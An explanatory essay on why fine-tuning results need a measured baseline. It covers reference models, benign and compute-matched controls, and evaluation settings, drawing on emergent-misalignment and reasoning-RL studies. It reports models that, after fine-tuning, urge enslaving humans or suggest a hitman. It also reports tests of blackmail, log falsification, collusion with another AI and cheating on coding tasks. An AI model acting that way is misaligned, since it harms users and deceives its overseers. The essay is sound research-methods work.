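# Baselines for Fine-Tuning Claims: Measuring the Untrained Model and Why Its Rate Depends on the Test Set

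## Why a rate measured after training needs a rate measured before it

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Companies use it to fit a general model to their own work, and safety researchers use it to find out what side effects a particular kind of training has. The results are often reported as a rate, such as the percentage of test conversations in which the fine-tuned model deceives the user, or the percentage of dangerous requests it refuses. Because that rate describes only the fine-tuned model, showing that fine-tuning changed the behaviour requires measuring the same behaviour in a model that did not get the training. This second model is called the reference model, and the rate at which it shows the behaviour on a given set of test prompts is the baseline rate.

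### The stages of training

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that produces text in response to other text. Its adjustable numbers, called weights, determine what it produces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers set the weights. The first stage, pretraining, takes weeks or months. Developers run the network through billions or trillions of examples and adjust the weights as it makes mistakes. A language model learns to predict text during this stage. The resulting pretrained model is good at continuing a document but bad at conversation, and may respond to a question by writing more questions.

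Post-training turns a pretrained model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a specific dataset, such as prompts paired with the answers they want. In reinforcement learning, they reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones. A pretrained model trained in these ways to answer as an assistant is called an instruction-tuned model, and the familiar chatbots all run on such models. Most of the experiments relevant here start from an instruction-tuned model and train it a little further, sometimes on only a few thousand examples.

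Many papers reserve the word "base" for pretrained models, while others use it for whatever model the fine-tuning started from. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) use it both ways in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They test pretrained models such as DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, but they also label a column "Base" when its scores appear to come from OpenAI's GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned assistant, before they fine-tuned it. A reader who finds a "base" rate in a results table therefore needs to check which kind of model it describes.

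### How researchers turn answers into a rate

A behaviour rate is one count divided by another, and calculating it requires several decisions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model gives harmful or malicious answers when the user hasn't asked for anything harmful. Their main evaluation set, the prompts on which they counted these answers, consisted of eight open questions. In one, the user asks what the model would do as ruler of the world, and in another, the user says they feel bored.

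A language model picks each piece of text at random from a list of weighted possibilities, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Researchers therefore sample many answers to each question. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely text. Betley and colleagues set it to 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

Nobody wants to read thousands of answers, so another language model, the judge model, scores them. Here the judge was GPT-4o. It read each question with its answer and rated from 0 to 100 how well the answer agreed with human values, and under a separate prompt it rated how coherent the answer was. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* gives the cut-offs: the researchers threw out answers with a coherence score below 50, and they counted an answer as misaligned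 if its alignment score fell below 30. For a model M and an evaluation set E, the rate is then

r(M, E) = (coherent answers that score below 30) ÷ (all coherent answers).

Suppose a hypothetical model gives 800 answers. If 50 are incoherent and 45 of the remaining 750 score below 30, the rate is 45 ÷ 750, or 6%.

That 6% depends on which questions, judge and cut-off the researchers chose. Raising the cut-off from 30 to 40, for example, could increase the rate without any change in the model. The cut-off also affects what a very low rate means. An answer that the judge scores at 45 may be rather bad advice but still doesn't count as misaligned, so a rate of 0% means that no answer scored below the cut-off, though many may have come close.

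### The effect of training is a difference

We can't yet tell what fine-tuning did to the model with the 6% rate. The statistician Paul Holland gave the general reason in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986): "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause." He writes Y<sub>t</sub>(u) for the outcome if a person or thing u gets the treatment t, and Y<sub>c</sub>(u) for the outcome if the same u gets the alternative, or control, c. The effect of the treatment is Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u).

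This definition is counterfactual because one of the two outcomes normally never happens. Holland's example is a child in fourth grade who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. A test at the end of the year can measure her score, but even a careful test can't show what she would have scored after a year of the standard programme.

Language models are much easier to deal with than children. The weights are a file. A researcher can copy it, fine-tune one copy, leave the other alone, and put the same questions to both. This is closer to another of Holland's examples, a light switch, where flicking the switch seems to reveal both outcomes so long as the light has not been flickering on its own. Sampled answers do flicker, which is why the comparison uses rates over many answers and not single replies. On an evaluation set E, then,

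effect on E = r(trained, E) − r(reference, E),

with the same E in both terms. The first term alone does not fix the result. Here is the invented 6% again, with different baselines:

| Baseline rate (reference model) | Rate after fine-tuning | Effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | a rise of 6 percentage points |
| 6% | 6% | no change |
| 20% | 6% | a fall of 14 percentage points |

"Fine-tuned model gives harmful answers 6% of the time" would be an accurate headline for every row, but in the bottom row it would make a successful safety intervention look like a hazard. Collecting a million more answers from the fine-tuned model would make the 6% estimate very precise, but it still wouldn't show how much fine-tuning changed the rate.

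A paper can report the rate before fine-tuning in a single sentence. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models to show particular behaviours, such as naming the owl as their favourite animal, and then checked whether other behaviours also appeared. Its chart has no bars for the model without fine-tuning because, according to the caption, that model showed both behaviours at a rate of 0% in every case. Readers can therefore treat the height of each bar as the change from that baseline.

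Holland's definition also leaves the choice of control c to the researcher. It might be no further training, or the same amount of training on harmless data. These can give different results because harmless fine-tuning also shifts behaviour. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such shifts in models trained on data with no intended slant.

### What "untrained" means

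People often call the reference model "untrained", which is slightly misleading because it means only "without the training under study". Betley and colleagues, for example, compare their fine-tuned GPT-4o with the original, which has been through pretraining and all of OpenAI's post-training. The original lacks only the few thousand examples whose effect they want to measure.

Researchers also use networks with random weights, which are literally untrained, as a comparison for a different purpose. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied sparse autoencoders to trained language models of various sizes and to the same models with randomised weights. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, in the hope that a person can name each one. In many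 settings, the automatic scores for how well the features could be explained were similar for the trained and randomised models. A high score alone therefore does not show that the tool has found something the network learned.

That is a good test of a measuring tool, but a network with random weights would be a very poor baseline for a claim about fine-tuning. It produces gibberish, and a coherence filter like the one above would discard nearly all of it. Even if some answers passed, the difference between that network and a fine-tuned GPT-4o would combine the effects of pretraining, post-training and fine-tuning, when the claim is only about fine-tuning.

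### Three claims that one number seems to support

A sentence such as "training on this data gives 6% misaligned answers" can pass for any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

The most modest is that the trained model does this: on these questions, it gives misaligned answers 6% of the time. One rate is enough. For some purposes it is also all that anyone needs. A company deciding whether to release the model cares how often it will harm users, and 6% is equally bad whether the fine-tuning caused it or the model was like that all along. (Whether the test questions resemble real use is another matter.)

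To show that training changed how often a model does something, a researcher needs the rate before training as well as the rate after. Most fine-tuning papers claim such a change, because they are about what a kind of data does to models. A reader deciding whether to avoid that data also relies on this claim.

To claim that this training changed the behaviour more than another training would, we need a baseline for each, because we are comparing two changes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that training on dataset A takes one model from 0% to 6%, and training on dataset B takes another from 14% to 15%. The model trained on B behaves worse, but A is the more harmful dataset, at least if harm means points added, because it added six percentage points and B added one.

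There is a convenient exception. If both trainings start from the same model and the researchers use the same questions, scored in the same way, the baseline is one number that appears in both differences, and it cancels:

(r(A, E) − r(reference, E)) − (r(B, E) − r(reference, E)) = r(A, E) − r(B, E).

In that case, you can tell from the two final rates which dataset added more points, but not how many points either one added or whether both improved the model.

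### Emergent misalignment, 20% against 0%

A well-known finding by Betley and colleagues depends heavily on its baseline. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a code-only reply that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. On coding prompts held back from training, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, which the original GPT-4o rarely did.

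The fine-tuned model unexpectedly gave misaligned answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it said that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested a hitman. It gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, which means broad bad behaviour that appears on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on a narrow task.

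The 20% rate of misaligned answers after fine-tuning is a finding because the original GPT-4o's rate was 0%. If the original model had already given such answers to a fifth of these questions, the experiment would have shown only that a model can learn to write insecure code, with no change in its wider behaviour to explain. Summaries do not always include both rates. The press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives both and notes that the questions were a specific set. The paper's abstract reports misaligned responses in "as many as 50% of cases", a figure from a newer model, GPT-4.1, but gives no baseline rate, so a reader of the abstract alone cannot calculate the increase.

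Both numbers hold only for the eight questions used to measure them. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original study chose those questions after the fact because they brought out interesting behaviour, and the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. A referee remarked in the peer review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that GPT-4o has a small misalignment rate even in general. This can be consistent with the reported 0%, because a model can give no answers past the cut-off on eight questions and still occasionally give them on others.

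The same referee wanted a larger set of questions. The researchers replied that their questions clearly showed the phenomenon exists, and that the exact size of the effect was not that important because it varies with the model and the evaluation prompt. They seem right about existence, since one set of questions on which the original model almost never misbehaves and the fine-tuned copy often does is enough to show that fine-tuning can cause misbehavior. But that result doesn't make 20% a general measure of how misaligned the model has become, or justify comparing it with a rate that other researchers measured for another dataset using different questions.

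## Choosing the model to compare against

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original, as Betley and colleagues did with GPT-4o, is usually the right place to start, but the difference between the two includes every effect of fine-tuning. Some of the change in GPT-4o may come from the security flaws in the fine-tuning data, from training on thousands of pieces of code, flawed or not, or from further training of any kind. Separating these effects requires a different reference model, and often more than one.

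### What each reference model subtracts

Subtracting a reference model's rate from the trained model's removes the effect of everything the two models share and leaves the effect of their differences. Researchers mostly choose among five kinds of reference model.

| Reference model | What it shares with the trained model | What the difference still contains |
|---|---|---|
| Exact starting checkpoint | All training before the fine-tuning | The whole fine-tuning run: the content of the answers, the topic, the format and the extra training |
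| Pretrained model | Pretraining only | All of post-training, plus the fine-tuning |
| Run that skips one stage | Every stage before and after the skipped one | The skipped stage, including the extra training it involved |
| Matched benign control | Earlier training, the prompts, the format and the amount of fine-tuning | Harmful answers in place of harmless ones |
| Compute-matched run | Earlier training and the amount of further training | One kind of training data in place of another |

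The model to compare against has to be the exact starting checkpoint, which is the saved copy of the weights from which fine-tuning began. Developers often release a pretrained model, an instruction-tuned model and several updates under nearly the same name, so the name alone may not identify the right checkpoint.

The pretrained model is the right reference if the fine-tuning started from it, or if the claim concerns post-training as a whole. It is a poor reference for a small fine-tuning run on a chat model, because the difference would include the effects of all the training that turned the pretrained model into an assistant. It is also awkward to test, since it may not answer questions at all. Schreiber and Goldstein avoided this problem by giving every model unfinished sentences to complete, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, which is a task that both pretrained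 and instruction-tuned models can do.

When researchers study a middle stage of training, the checkpoint from just before it is a poor baseline for the finished model, because later stages changed that model too. They need a second complete training run that omits only the stage under study.

A matched benign control is a copy of the starting model fine-tuned in the same way and on the same prompts, but with harmless answers. Soligo (2025) describes one way to make the data. GPT-4o lists subtopics of a subject such as medicine, writes harmless questions on each, and writes two answers to every question, one subtly wrong and one correct. The researchers train one copy of the model on the wrong answers and another on the correct ones. Betley, Tan and colleagues used similar control datasets in *Emergent Misalignment*, the paper that first reported the misalignment, to isolate the conditions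 under which it appears.

A compute-matched run uses the same amount of training compute as the treated model, but trains on ordinary data. This control matters most in reinforcement learning, where a long run on almost anything can change how a model behaves.

### Splitting an effect into two parts

With both the starting checkpoint and a benign control, a researcher can divide the total effect of a fine-tuning run:

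(treated − start) = (benign control − start) + (treated − benign control).

Each name stands for that model's rate on the same evaluation set. The benign control's rate cancels out, so the equation always holds. (benign control − start) is the effect of harmless training of this kind, and (treated − benign control) is the additional effect of the harmful content.

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) show how large the harmless part can be. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and another on secure code, then gave all the models two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT (313 requests) and HEx-PHI (300). The rate here is the share of all requests that drew a coherent, harmful answer.

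| | StrongREJECT | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0% | 0% |
| After secure code (benign control) | 9.90% | 15.00% |
| After insecure code (treated) | 19.81% | 28.67% |
| Benign control − start | 9.90 points | 15.00 points |
| Treated − benign control | 9.91 points | 13.67 points |

Fine-tuning on insecure code raised the rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 0% to almost 20%, but fine-tuning on secure code raised it about half as much. "Half" is a rough figure because it is based on only 31 harmful answers from the secure-code model and 62 from the insecure-code model. Other experiments have found that harmless data accounts for much less of the increase. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built prompt-matched controls for 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, and the models trained on those controls showed little change on the whole.

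Which part matters depends on who is asking. Schreiber and Goldstein count only the gap between the insecure-code model and the secure-code model as emergent misalignment, which makes sense for a claim about insecure code. A company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own secure code should care about the other part, the gap between the secure-code model and the starting model, because the insecure-minus-secure figure leaves out the risk that applies to it.

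The two parts can also cancel. Suppose the starting model's rate is 10%, the benign control's is 4% and the treated model's is 10%. Harmless training lowers the rate by six percentage points and the harmful answers raise it by six, so the total effect is zero. A researcher who measured only the starting model and the treated model would report that the harmful data had no effect.

A poorly chosen control makes the split unreliable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a case where the contrast data raised the rate of misaligned answers at least as much as the treatment did. The untouched model gave no misaligned answers, while copies trained on insecure code gave between 1.75% and 5.25%, depending on the random seed and the length of training. Copies trained on "educational" data, in which the user asks for insecure code in order to learn from it,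 gave between 4.5% and 8%. The uncertainty intervals are wide and overlap, so the order may be chance. But anyone who subtracted the educational rate from the insecure rate without measuring the untouched model would have got a negative number, and might have concluded that insecure code makes models safer.

### How far harmless training moves the rate

A model's safety behaviour is fairly easy to disturb. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on data with no harmful content typically makes a chat model much more likely to answer harmful requests, and that the rate at which it answers them sometimes peaks after as few as 100 training examples. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two models became substantially less safe than their starting checkpoints after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, though the decline was smaller than after training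 on harmful data.

Those results concern requests that a model ought to refuse. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, looked instead at the open questions that researchers use to detect emergent misalignment. They repeated two experiments by other researchers to test whether merely odd data could produce the effect. One dataset had 5,000 exchanges expressing unpopular tastes in art, music, colours and architecture. The other had 200 correct, harmless answers that involved excrement, such as practical facts about manure or stool samples.

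They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on each dataset and sampled 150 answers to each of Betley and colleagues' eight questions, or 1,200 answers per model.

| Training data | Coherent answers | Misaligned answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpopular tastes | 918 | 54 | 5.88% |
| Excrement | 1,039 | 47 | 4.52% |

For comparison, Gupta and colleagues cite another study's rate of 4.01% for a model fine-tuned on deliberately misaligned code. Someone who finds a 4% rate after training on insecure code therefore can't assume that the insecurity caused it.

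Gupta and colleagues do not report alongside these two rates how often the original Llama model gives misaligned answers to the same questions, so the shift caused by training could be smaller than the rates suggest. The rates also depend on the judge model, as the same researchers showed by rescoring the answers with another one. About 23% of the answers from the model trained on unpopular tastes failed the coherence test, which suggests that this training may have damaged the model more generally. Gupta and colleagues say that the experiment cannot distinguish weakened safety training from lost ability or a change in the model's persona.

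In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small instruction-tuned model, on five public datasets that people might actually train on. The datasets covered medical reasoning, finance questions, customer support, cybersecurity and fantasy fiction. Hao and Andrews sampled 15 answers to each of the 48 questions that the original emergent misalignment study had fixed in advance. Several of the fine-tuned models appeared to show emergent misalignment under the usual judge instructions.

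Then they read the flagged answers. A user with no diving lessons asked the fiction-trained model about trying out borrowed scuba gear in the ocean, and got a long, rambling comic monologue. In a related experiment, models trained to produce database queries or structured data answered people's questions in those formats. The judge had marked such answers as misaligned, understandably, since they don't help someone in trouble. But they show a style carried over from the training data, with little sign of a broader shift towards harmful aims. Less often, a flagged answer seemed to come from lost competence, as when the customer-support model assured a user that it was safe to push a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet.

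Hao and Andrews rewrote the judge's instructions to describe the training data and to count only a general shift towards a misaligned persona. The rates fell, and they concluded that the finance and fiction data had caused at most trace amounts of emergent misalignment, on certain types of question. However, instructions that allow for carried-over style may lead the judge to excuse answers that are also harmful, and Hao and Andrews acknowledge that the categories overlap. A matched benign control is another partial fix. If the control model has learned the same style from harmless answers, the style should inflate both models' rates by a similar amount, so most of its effect should cancel out when one rate is subtracted from the other.

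Another of their experiments shows why harmless-looking control data needs checking. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B on the preferred answers from hh-rlhf, a public collection of conversations in which people chose the better of two replies. They left the answers unaltered for some copies, and for others put them in capitals, put them in lower case or removed the punctuation. They compared the reformatted versions with both the untouched Qwen3-4B and the version trained on unaltered answers. No change in formatting produced significantly more misalignment than the unaltered data did. If they had compared only with the untouched model, any effect of the conversations themselves would have looked like an effect of the formatting. Hao and Andrews later decided that hh-rlhf had been the wrong choice, because the better of two replies can still be a bad one. A supposedly benign control trained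 on such replies may itself be somewhat harmful, which would make the treated model's extra harm look too small.

### Three runs instead of two

An experiment at OpenAI shows how much a third model can change the interpretation of a result. The researchers asked whether AI systems become misaligned partly because they are trained on so much text about misaligned AI. Tice and colleagues had previously found that training on stories of misbehaving AI increased misbehaviour, and that stories of well-behaved AI might reduce it. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Korbak, Raymond and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect holds in a larger and more realistic training process.

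The three models compared all started from the same pretrained model, which was about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. One trained on 230,000 documents in which an AI chooses the aligned action, and another on 230,000 in which an AI chooses the misaligned one. Each set contained about 340 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of invented news articles, film plots, textbook chapters and similar texts. The third model skipped this step. All three then went through the same further training in mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training, and performed about equally well on standard science and programming tests.

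On multiple-choice questions close to the training documents, the model trained on aligned documents did best, as expected, the model trained on misaligned documents did worst, and the model trained on neither fell in between. The gaps were smaller than those Tice and colleagues had found, and even smaller on textbook questions, which were slightly less like the training documents.

The chat tests looked quite different. They covered deception, blackmail, compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models and several other behaviours. Both models trained on documents scored at or above the model with neither on every test. On most tests the two scored about the same as each other. The model with aligned documents did better on the blackmail test, but the model with *misaligned* documents did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. With only two of the three models, a researcher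 could have reached any of these conclusions:

| Models compared | What the chat tests would seem to show |
|---|---|
| Aligned documents and neither | Reading about good AI improves behaviour |
| Misaligned documents and neither | Reading about bad AI improves behaviour |
| Aligned and misaligned documents | The documents make little consistent difference |

Comparing a model trained on aligned documents with one trained on misaligned documents is a natural and fairly good test of whether the moral of the stories matters, but it doesn't show that both sets of stories were associated with better behaviour. Comparing the first model with one trained on neither kind is worse, because readers may credit the improvement to the good example in the stories. Korbak and colleagues suggest that documents of either kind may make the subject of alignment more prominent to the model, whatever the AI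 in the story does.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because no model was trained on neutral documents. Unlike the third model, the two document models were trained on text about AI alignment, but they were also trained on 340 million extra tokens of fiction and articles. A fourth model, trained on the same amount of text about gardening or shipping, would separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the extra training.

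The agentic tests gave the models tasks where they could take actions, such as secretly breaking rules or cheating on coding problems with no honest solution. The model with aligned documents did best at avoiding collusion with another AI and falsified logs least, but it did worst on a test about verifying long documents. Averaged over the tests, the three models did not differ significantly. This was the most important result for anyone hoping to make AI agents safer by training them on good examples, and it gave them little encouragement.

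### Same compute, different data

In the same experiment, alignment scores on all the chat tests except blackmail rose during the ordinary reinforcement learning that followed, even though that training did not aim at alignment. So a researcher who adds a safety ingredient to reinforcement learning and compares the result with the model before reinforcement learning may credit the ingredient with an improvement that would have happened without it.

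Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, avoided this in their main comparison. They tested whether rewarding traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic conversations improves behaviour elsewhere. Their treated model spent 95% of its training on OpenAI's standard mix of data and 5% on the new conversations. The reference model started from the same point and used the same amount of compute, all of it on the standard mix. The treated model scored better on 44 of 53 evaluations that the researchers had not built for this purpose, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant after a correction for multiple testing.

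The difference measures the effect of replacing 5% of the standard data with the new conversations. It doesn't show whether that effect came from the conversations or from the rewards attached to them. To find out, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and for following instructions. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, so this kind of control keeps the prompts and changes what earns a reward. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten selected evaluations, while the model with the beneficial-trait rewards improved on seven, which is good evidence that the rewards mattered.

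Later in the same paper, Jagadeesh and colleagues use a different reference model, which weakens their claim. To test whether their training also protects a model against harmful fine-tuning, they trained models to give bad medical advice and measured how far their alignment scores dropped. On one general misalignment test, the beneficial-trait model's score fell by 0.08, while the reference model's fell by 0.36. But this reference model was the one from before reinforcement learning, and as the researchers point out, a long run of any sort of reinforcement learning might make a model harder to corrupt. They could have tested this by putting the compute-matched model from their main experiment through the same harmful fine-tuning.

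### When the right model is unavailable

Sometimes no amount of care will produce the ideal reference model, and the claim has to shrink to fit the comparison that remains.

Many "pretrained" models are no longer purely pretrained in the usual sense. Qwen2's developers, for example, used earlier Qwen models to write some of its pretraining text and mixed in instruction data. Such a model may have been trained on many examples of assistant behaviour before it was fine-tuned as an assistant. Pretrained models also refuse harmful requests far more often than people used to assume. The pretrained versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, while the chat models built on them refused 90%. These figures are approximate because they count answers that open with stock refusal phrases.

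A researcher who assumed that the pretrained rate was zero would attribute 90 points to post-training, when the measured difference is 42. Transcripts of ChatGPT on the web may explain some of the early refusals, but probably not all of them, since LLaMA 1 was trained on text that predates ChatGPT and still refused about half the requests. The researcher can still say that post-training made these models refuse more often. Supporting the stronger claim, that refusal comes from post-training, would require a model whose pretraining text contained no refusals, and text from the internet is full of people saying they can't help.

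Closed models present a different difficulty. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-4o through its servers, so researchers could question the original and the fine-tuned copy, but they could not download either or inspect checkpoints from the middle of training. Schreiber and Goldstein used such checkpoints in open models to find when misalignment appeared. For GPT-4o, they had to train again with a lower learning rate, which adjusts the weights less at each step. That showed that the lower rate causes less misalignment, but not when misalignment began in the original run.

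Outsiders also can't rerun a company's post-training with one stage left out, but they can compare the products it has released. In one such comparison, Jagadeesh and colleagues report that scores for beneficial traits rose from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.5 Thinking. This supports the claim that the newer models behave better on that evaluation. It can't show which training change was responsible, because successive products differ in many ways at once.

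A company may also withdraw or alter the reference model. The name researchers use to access a closed model is often an alias, which the company can point at a different version. For this reason, *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) treats saved answers as the record of its experiments on closed models. A new judge can rescore saved answers after the original model is gone, but researchers can no longer ask that model new questions. The baseline then covers only the questions they had already asked, and the effect of fine-tuning on any other evaluation set is unknown. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original's successor may still be useful, but it doesn't measure what the fine-tuning did.

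### Whether better controls delay warnings

One objection is that matched controls and extra runs take time. If a kind of training might make AI systems dangerous, a researcher who waits for the results could raise the alarm too late. Gupta and colleagues accept that a false alarm may do far less harm than a missed catastrophe, and that calls for more evidence have helped to delay regulation of tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. The risks are also new and hard to measure, so a strict standard of proof could screen out the warnings that matter.

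Gupta and colleagues reply by separating how people act on a finding from how they describe it. Evidence that a model behaves badly under particular test conditions can justify closer monitoring, further experiments, documentation, outside evaluation and incident reports without proof of the cause. But researchers should not write as if acting on weak evidence made it strong. Gupta and colleagues worry that repeated overclaiming would draw limited safety resources towards the wrong problems and make people less likely to believe a real warning.

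This seems right, but how much control is worth running depends heavily on the type of reference model. Testing the starting checkpoint only requires asking it the same questions, so urgency rarely justifies skipping it when the model is still available. A benign control needs another fine-tuning run, but for the models of up to 32 billion parameters that Soligo describes, a run takes between a few minutes and an hour on a single processor. The objection is more serious for large reinforcement learning runs, where a compute-matched control could double the cost. A laboratory that sees alarming behaviour after such a run should report it straight away, give the rates before and after training, and say that it has not yet tested whether ordinary training of the same length would have produced the same behaviour.

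## Measuring the reference model under the same conditions

A researcher can choose the right reference model and still get the baseline wrong. The prompt may confuse the model, for example, or the scoring software may not recognise its answers. Write b for the amount by which a test setup moves a model's measured rate away from its true rate, meaning the rate under the conditions that the claim is about. Then

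measured effect = r(trained, E) − r(reference, E) + b(trained) − b(reference).

The two errors cancel if they are equal. But if the setup lowers the reference model's score by 15 points and doesn't change the trained model's, training that achieved nothing will appear to have added 15 points.

Mistakes that lower the reference model's score are easier to miss than mistakes that lower the trained model's. People who develop a training method usually test the trained model many times and fix whatever looks broken. They may run the reference model only once, on default settings, and a low score doesn't prompt them to look for a mistake because it makes their method look good.

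### Settings that both models should share

Most of the settings that matter are mundane, and nearly all of them can push the reference model's rate in either direction.

| Setting | How it can lower the reference model's rate | How it can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Wording that only the trained model has practised on | Worked examples that only the reference model gets |
| Chat template (the markers that show who is speaking) | An instruction-tuned model answers worse without its template | A pretrained model may answer better without one |
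| System prompt (standing instructions before the conversation) | "Be honest" suppresses lying | A ruthless role invites it |
| Temperature | A low setting makes rare answers rarer | A high setting brings them out |
| Token limit | Long solutions stop before the final answer | A harmful-looking answer stops before its warning |
| Answer parsing | The software misses a correct answer in an unexpected format | It picks up a correct number that the model mentioned in passing |
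| Judge version | A lenient judge flags fewer answers | A strict judge flags more |
| Threshold | "Below 30" leaves out answers that score exactly 30 | "30 or below" includes them |
| Refusals and incoherent answers | Keeping them in the total dilutes the rate | Dropping them concentrates it |

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much several of these settings affect scores on maths problems. They tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Changing only the temperature moved a model's score by up to 15 percentage points. The same model's score on AIME 2024, a 30-question competition paper, differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters. Some of that difference is luck, since one question is worth 3.3 points. Switching between two evaluation packages changed one model's score from 22.2% to 17.7%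 and left another's at 26.6%, so a researcher can't correct for the package by adding a constant.

Published scores come from different setups. DeepSeek tested its small reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6, allowed 32,768 tokens per answer and averaged 64 attempts. Oat-Zero, another maths model, was tested at a temperature of 0 with a limit of 3,000 tokens and one attempt. Copying a baseline from another paper saves a run, but the gap between that baseline and the fine-tuned model's score then includes the effect of any differences in setup.

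The last row of the table can mislead even when both models are treated the same way. Suppose each model gives 1,000 answers, of which 45 are misaligned. Fine-tuning has made 250 of the trained model's answers incoherent, while 10 of the reference model's are. As a share of coherent answers, the misalignment rates are 6% for the trained model and about 4.5% for the reference model. As a share of all answers, both are 4.5%. The researcher has to report how many incoherent answers were excluded for each model, or readers can't tell whether misaligned answers became more common or coherent ones rarer.

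Maths tests have a similar problem with models that decline to answer. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can turn abstentions into confident answers. If a test gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", guessing can raise the score but never lower it. The trained model may therefore score higher while becoming less useful to someone who needs to know when it is unsure.

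### Seven papers about learning to reason

A dispute about reinforcement learning shows how large a baseline error can get. Researchers usually train a model on maths by rewarding it when its final answer matches the known answer. In 2025, several papers reported big improvements from much odder rewards. *Spurious Rewards*, later accepted at ICML, reported that a model improved a great deal when it was rewarded at random.

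Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven of these papers in a 2025 critique, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. They compared the score each paper gave for its model before training with the developer's official figure or with the result from standardised tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, but did not run the models themselves. In most of the papers, the starting score was much too low.

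The clearest example is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained model from Alibaba that specialises in maths. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, *Spurious Rewards* gives it 49.4%, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Two other papers, *Absolute Zero* and *SimpleRL-Zoo*, also put it at about 64%. The gap recurs for some of its relatives:

| Pretrained model | Score in *Spurious Rewards* | Score in the standardised run | Gap |
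|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.3% | 14.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 51.7% | 15.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 64.6% | 23.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0% | 3.3% | 0.3 points |

The higher baseline of 64.3% changes what the odd rewards seem to achieve. We can compare it with Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores after training, which we get by adding the claimed gains to 49.4%.

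| What earned a reward | Claimed gain | Score after training | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 points | 78.2% | 13.9 points |
| The model's own majority answer | 26.5 points | 75.9% | 11.6 points |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 points | 74.0% | 9.7 points |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 21.4 points | 70.8% | 6.5 points |
| The right answer format | 16.4 points | 65.8% | 1.5 points |

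Measured from the low baseline, the gain from random rewards is about three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Measured from the higher baseline, it is about half, and rewarding the format produces almost no gain.

Chandak and colleagues found that in quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the properly tested starting model. One method rewarded a model for being confident. In that paper's test, the starting model did badly on the GSM8K maths problems, largely because it did not follow the answer format. With the usual format, the untrained model beat the trained one. A second method, INTUITOR, also rewarded the model's own certainty, and the trained model did not beat the starting model's official score.

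That official score came from a test with a few worked examples in the prompt, while the trained model was given none. Chandak and colleagues admit that the comparison isn't entirely fair, but argue that worked examples require no training, so training that is supposed to improve reasoning should at least outperform them.

For the other papers, they had to guess at the cause and mostly suspected the temperature. One team tested at a temperature of 0, although Qwen warns in its documentation that this makes its models worse.

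### Would a better test raise both scores?

A reader of the critique pointed out that the untrained model's 64.3% comes from one test setup and the scores after training come from another. The better setup might add 15 points to every model, trained or not, and the claimed gains would then still hold. Checking this would require running both models in the same setup.

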